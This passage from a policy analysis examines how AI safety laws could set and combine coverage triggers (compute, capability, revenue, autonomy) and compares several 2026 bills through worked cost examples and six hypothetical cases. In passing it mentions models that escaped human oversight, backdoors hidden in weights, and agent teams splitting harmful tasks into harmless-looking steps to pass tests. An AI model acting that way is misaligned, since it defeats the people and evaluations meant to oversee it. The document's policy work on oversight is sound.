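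Opponents of delegation usually worry more that coverage will expand. Arnold and Bernardo describe the fear that officials will use a law on extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots, or increase the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. A power that only allows narrower coverage, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, removes this worry, but it also means nobody can extend coverage quickly when models with a dangerous ability become cheap to develop. This is a poor trade for catastrophic risks, because failing to cover a dangerous model is harder to correct than covering a safe one.

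How much to delegate also depends on the duty being imposed, since covering a harmless model by mistake does much more harm under a licensing rule than under a reporting rule. Legislators could reasonably let an agency widen a reporting duty on its own but keep more control over which models need approval.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that a regulator could easily keep model-based triggers up to date. They note that a system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Changing a training-compute threshold doesn't help if training compute is no longer the right thing to measure.

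US export controls on supercomputers used a limit on theoretical operations per second, which the Clinton administration had to raise repeatedly as ordinary computers became faster. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and *Legal Considerations* describes several years in which the controls were "ineffective at best". An agency therefore needs the power to change the measure as well as the limit. This gives it more discretion, so the safeguards matter more.

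### Safeguards

A purpose clause states what a change in coverage is meant to achieve and gives courts a basis for rejecting one that goes too far. The purpose can determine whether a threshold should rise or fall. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold as the largest models grow. A clause about the ability to cause mass casualties would suggest lowering it as models need less compute to gain that ability. Arnold and Bernardo offer sample wording that would let a regulator cover either the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk.

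Fixed review dates make changes more predictable and prevent officials from forgetting the subject. However, a review can end with no change year after year. Publishing the reasons, as the FRONTIER Act requires, helps because outsiders can compare them with the evidence. Article 51 of the AI Act sets no review date and does not require an explanation when the threshold stays the same.

The official in charge also needs expertise and data. California's Department of Technology normally approves and oversees the state's own IT projects. Under SB 53, developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risks to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to the summaries. Developers must also publish a report for each new model, but they don't have to include the model's training compute. The department could therefore recommend a compute threshold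 without knowing how much compute developers use.

Data from covered companies still wouldn't reveal dangerous models below the threshold. To find those, an agency needs the power to test a sample of uncovered models or to request information from their developers, as the Commission can.

Automatic indexing adjusts a threshold by formula, without a decision by officials. It works well for revenue tests, since inflation figures are public and reliable. At 3% inflation, a $500 million threshold would become about $672 million after ten years. Indexing a compute threshold is harder because estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely. A law could instead limit how far officials may move the threshold each year. If they could raise or lower a threshold of 10^26 FLOP by at most a factor of three a year, it would be between about 1.1 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^26 after two years. Such a limit would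 help companies plan, but it would be too tight if a breakthrough cut the compute needed for a given capability 50-fold. The law would therefore also need an emergency exception.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date, which forces legislators to reconsider it. The evaluation program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This guards against an agency outlasting its purpose, but a deadlocked Congress could let the program lapse just as models were becoming more dangerous. It would be safer to apply the sunset to emergency changes instead. For example, an agency could lower a threshold immediately, and the old one would return after a year unless the agency had completed the normal process by then.

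Courts are better at stopping an agency from going too far than at making it act. A developer that thinks a new threshold is too low has money, lawyers and a reason to sue, but someone who fears an uncovered model may struggle to convince a US court that they have suffered the kind of harm needed to bring a case. Inaction is easier to challenge when a law sets a deadline. The EU's legislators gave the Commission until December 2013 to adopt delegated acts on how to identify chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires new thresholds only "when necessary", so a government that sued over an outdated one would have to prove that a change was needed.

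## Combined triggers tested on hard cases

Each trigger misses some dangerous models when used alone, but a law can combine several. It can cover only models that meet all of them, cover models that meet any one, or apply the triggers in order, starting with those that take the least effort to check.

### All, any, or in sequence

Suppose again that 5 of 100 models are dangerous. A compute trigger covers 20 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones. A quick capability test flags 13 of the 100, including 3 of the dangerous ones. Two dangerous models and 4 harmless ones meet both conditions.

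| Rule | Models under the full burden | Harmless models among them | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 20 | 16 | 1 |
| Quick test alone | 13 | 10 | 2 |
| Both | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Either | 27 | 22 | 0 |
| Either, then a full test | About 7 | About 2 | 0.5 on average |

The full test in the last row catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If a quick test costs $10,000, a full test $500,000 and the full burden $50 million per model, requiring both triggers costs about $300 million in total and accepting either costs about $1.35 billion. The sequence costs about $350 million, a sixth more than requiring both, but catches more than twice as many dangerous models.

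Accepting either trigger works well here because the two miss different models. If one trigger misses a share *m*₁ of dangerous models, another misses *m*₂, and their errors are unrelated, then

- accepting either misses *m*₁ × *m*₂
- requiring both misses 1 − (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂).

If one trigger misses 20% of the models it should catch, the other misses 40%, and their misses are independent, a rule that applies when either trigger is met misses 8%, and a rule that requires both misses 52%. But if the quick test caught only models that the compute trigger had already caught, adding it would not help. Revenue and training compute are a poor pair for this reason, since both miss cheap models from small companies, and compute is better paired with a direct test of ability.

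To protect small companies, legislators often make a law apply only when several conditions are met. While SB 53 was in committee, the California State Assembly added a $100 million revenue test to the compute test so that the law would not overburden start-ups. The EU requires a model to meet only one of two conditions, the compute threshold or designation.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* defines frontier models by "a combination of thresholds" for compute, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. It leaves open whether to exempt small companies by revenue or by research spending. That choice determines whether the law covers a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has no sales.

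### Three bills that come close to a full burden

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 that used a sequence of triggers. It sorted AI systems into four tiers, from low to extremely high concern, and required permits for the higher tiers. Developers of narrow tools such as fraud detectors could apply for a fast exemption. *RTFB*, Zvi's commentary on the bill, also lists hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers among the bill's provisions. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk. The bill never became law, but two proposals from late 2026 resemble it.

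Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. In September, he had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and said he wanted a law to require them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would license the release of advanced models and rely on independent verification organizations to test them. They see it as formalizing what the Trump administration already does.

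Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft on December 2. Under the proposal, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Maloy comes close to defining an affirmative burden when she says companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

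| | Center for AI Policy bill | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Higher tiers of concern, with a fast exemption for narrow tools | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Internal use | Can count, since permits are not only for release | The license is for release | Counts |
| What the developer must show | That the system merits a permit | That the model merits approval | That the model meets government safety standards |
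| Who tests or decides | A federal agency | Independent verification organizations test | Government evaluators test, and the Commerce Secretary can block |

The definitions of "advanced" and "frontier" matter as much as the duties. If either 2026 bill adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold common in American law, it would impose a strict test on the largest models but none on a dangerous model trained with a hundredth as much compute.

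The SAFE AI Act would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) limit how fast capabilities grow, limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models, and require a set level of human oversight. Limits on inputs could apply before there is a model to test, unlike a release license or a test before internal deployment. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. The main exception is the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model, which would begin almost immediately.

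A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and that Politico published in October, puts the burden of proof on the government. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model was dangerous. The court would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A model that nobody understands would stay unreleased under the MONITOR Act but could go on sale under Anthropic's draft.

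### Six cases

The cases below have invented details. Assume that every system except the weather model is dangerous.

1. A start-up distills a frontier model into a small one, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the weights. The small model is nearly as good at hacking as the original.
2. A large technology company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that only predicts the weather.
3. A university team trains a tool for designing genetic sequences with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.
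4. A leading developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only in-house, to do AI research with little review.
5. A small security firm takes another company's two-year-old model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, connects it to hacking tools and lets it run unattended.
6. A start-up runs 1,000 agents as one team to look for flaws in software. The agents use 12 cheap models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

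The table uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a size threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. The capability trigger is serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, the domain trigger is the EU's list of high-risk uses, and the autonomy trigger is doing long tasks without human approval. In the sequence, a model gets a full test if it meets any of these triggers or if a quick test suggests danger. If it fails the full test, the full burden applies.

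| Case | Compute | Capability | Domain | Autonomy | Size | Full burden under the sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distilled open model | No | Yes | No | Depends on the user | No | Yes, if someone tests it |
| 2. Weather model | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3. Biological design tool | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if the tests cover biology |
| 4. In-house research model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if internal use counts |
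| 5. Older model with new tools | No | Only with the tools | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the test includes the tools |
| 6. Team of cheap models | No | Only as a team | No | Yes | No | Yes, if the test covers the team |

A rule that required both the compute and size triggers would cover only two of the six cases, the weather model and the in-house model. Requiring all five triggers would cover none, and requiring any one would cover all six, including the weather model. The domain trigger covers none of the six because the EU wrote its list mainly for decisions about people and for physical safety. That is a reason to leave domain out of a rule on catastrophic risk.

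The sequence gives the right answer in all six cases, but five of those answers have a condition attached.

### Finding the small models worth testing

A first filter based on compute alone would miss the distilled model. Testing every small model would solve this, but if developers published 20,000 fine-tuned models a month, a $10,000 quick test for each would cost $200 million a month. Most of that money would be spent on low-risk models, such as chatbots that play characters or summarize contracts.

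A better first filter would use warning signs the developer already knows about. The start-up knows that it trained on a frontier model's answers and that it plans to publish the weights. A law could require a quick test for any model with both features. This would still miss a developer that concealed where its training data came from, so officials would also need to test a sample of popular models. Websites that host open models could run an automated version of the test before listing one, which would spread the cost of testing and catch some of the developers that lied.

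Nobody can take back weights once they are published, so the quick test and any full test have to come before publication, even if the same model could safely start as a hosted service while testing continued.

### Two narrow scientific models

The weather model used about 1,700 times as much training compute as the biological tool, and its developer is far richer. Triggers based on compute or developer size therefore cover the harmless weather model but miss the dangerous biological tool.

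The EU's systemic-risk rules don't cover the weather model because they apply only to general-purpose models, and the Center for AI Policy's fast exemption would probably have excluded it too. Automatic exclusion takes less work, but an application gives an official a chance to notice something odd. Narrowness is the wrong reason to exempt a model from a rule about catastrophic harm, since the biological tool is just as narrow as the weather model and is dangerous because of the one thing it does well.

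An exemption should instead depend on the subject of the training data. A form could ask whether the developer trained the model on data about pathogens, toxins, weapons or software flaws. The weather company could answer no to all four in a few minutes. The university team would answer yes to the first and go on to a test, which most biological models would probably pass. A general-purpose model trained partly on virus data would also have to take the test.

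### Use inside the developer

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act seem to treat the in-house research model differently, since the MONITOR Act's license is for release. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for models to be examined more before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They cited incidents earlier that year in which models had escaped human oversight.

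A law that covers internal use has to specify when internal deployment begins, because developers have to run a model to study it. Suppose ten researchers try a model in a sealed environment on Monday, and by Friday 2,000 engineers are using it to write the company's code. Internal deployment began at some point that week. A threshold based on the number of users would be easy to evade, and it would miss a single engineer who gave the model access to the whole training system. A better threshold is the moment when the model can change anything outside the sealed environment, such as working code, another model's training or an outside website.

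This line would sometimes cover harmless experiments, but a company could apply in advance for permission to run a whole class of them. Officials would have to learn that a company had crossed the line. Evaluators who work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, are much more likely to notice than an agency that waits for a report. But they might come to depend on the staff they are supposed to check, so an agency would have good reason to rotate them.

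### New tools and teams of agents

Connecting an older model to hacking tools does not change its training compute, so the security firm would not become the provider of a modified model under the EU's one-third guideline. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible because it lets officials write the criteria for what counts as a substantial modification of a model. They would have 180 days to do so, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Those criteria could include the addition of powerful new tools, although the bill's other thresholds would still exempt a small firm using a model below 10^26 FLOP.

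The firm that adds the tools should have to show that the combined system is safe, since it chose the tools and can remove them. But it shouldn't have to prove everything about the model again. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. If the original developer's evidence assumed that the model had no hacking tools, the security firm would know exactly what evidence was missing. It could rely on the old evidence about training and add its own tests of the combined system.

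The team of agents is harder to define. None of its 12 models comes near 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but together they total 1.08 × 10^26. Adding up their compute would be a mistake, because a company that used 12 small models for unrelated jobs would reach the same total. The sum would also count 1,000 copies of one small model only once, though they might make a more dangerous team.

It makes more sense to treat agents as one system if the same company controls them and they share a goal or pass work to each other. The number of agents could then be a first filter, since the company and its cloud provider can count them. This filter would flag many harmless teams, such as one that translates manuals, so a large team should trigger a test and not the full burden of showing that the system is safe. The tester would have to run the whole team, because agents can divide a harmful task into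 steps that each look harmless. That makes the test expensive, and a result for 1,000 agents may not hold for 10,000.

### When the developer is abroad or unknown

All of this assumes that officials can reach the company that must provide the evidence. They can't if the distilled model comes from a foreign start-up with no local office, or from an anonymous account. CSIS found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 would also have put some on compute providers and auditors. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, provided for oversight of chips and rented computing as well as models.

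If officials can't reach the developer, the first company they can reach that offers the model to others should have to show that it is safe. A cloud company that hosts the model for paying customers can test it, monitor its use and turn it off. But it can't say how the developer trained the model or whether somebody hid a backdoor in it, so its evidence will be weaker than the developer's. A regulator could accept this evidence for a hosted service with strong monitoring, but not for distributing the weights more widely.

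The burden of testing a model shouldn't fall on every business that uses it. If 1,000 companies each paid $500,000 to test the same weights, they would spend $500 million on tests that a public laboratory could run once. The laboratory could publish a list of models that had passed, and a hospital that used one to summarize notes would only have to check the list and test its own application.

No version of this rule stops a criminal from downloading the weights from a foreign website and running them privately. A cloud company could refuse to host the model, which would limit how many copies the criminal could run at once. Beyond that, an affirmative burden can do little about a model that is already public, and governments would have to rely on other protections, such as repairing software flaws and screening DNA orders.

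### Too complex to obey or enforce

The obvious objection to combining triggers is that it would be too hard to tell whom the law covers. A company would need to know its training compute, its affiliates' revenue, its test results, its customers' settings and the source of its data. If it has a 95% chance of classifying itself correctly under each of five triggers, and errors are independent, its chance of getting all five right is only about 77%. Large developers can pay lawyers to reduce that risk, so complexity could favor the companies the law is mainly aimed at.

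The agency would have the same difficulty on a larger scale. It would need enough experts in biology, cybersecurity and AI agents to give an answer before a model went out of date. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would pass much of the work to private verification organizations, which the agency would also have to supervise. In his article on Anthropic's draft, Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who predicts that without licensing or standards, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, in a framework that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed in June. That would help only if CAISI's staff grew along with its duties.

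The objection is strong if every company must apply every trigger, but much weaker if the triggers are applied in sequence and most companies stop early. The first step could be a page of questions about facts the developer already knows: planned compute, the subjects in the training data, whether it copied another model, whether it will publish the weights, and what the system can do without approval. A company that used little compute and answered no to the other questions would have nothing more to do. In the worked example, 73 of the 100 models never reach a full test, and only about 7 reach the full burden.

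A sequence also makes mistakes cheaper, because a harmless company that wrongly sends itself to the second step pays for a test instead of a $50 million approval process. The lower cost gives companies less reason to stop just short of a threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* reports that some observers worry SB 53's thresholds create a "regulatory cliff". If passing 10^26 FLOP led only to a $500,000 test, a developer would gain little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25.

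But a dangerous model that leaves the sequence early never gets a proper test, so the answers have to be easy to check and the penalties for false ones high. In unclear cases, a company could ask the agency for a binding answer within, say, 30 days. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could launch a hosted service that it could later withdraw, but it should still have to wait before publishing weights.
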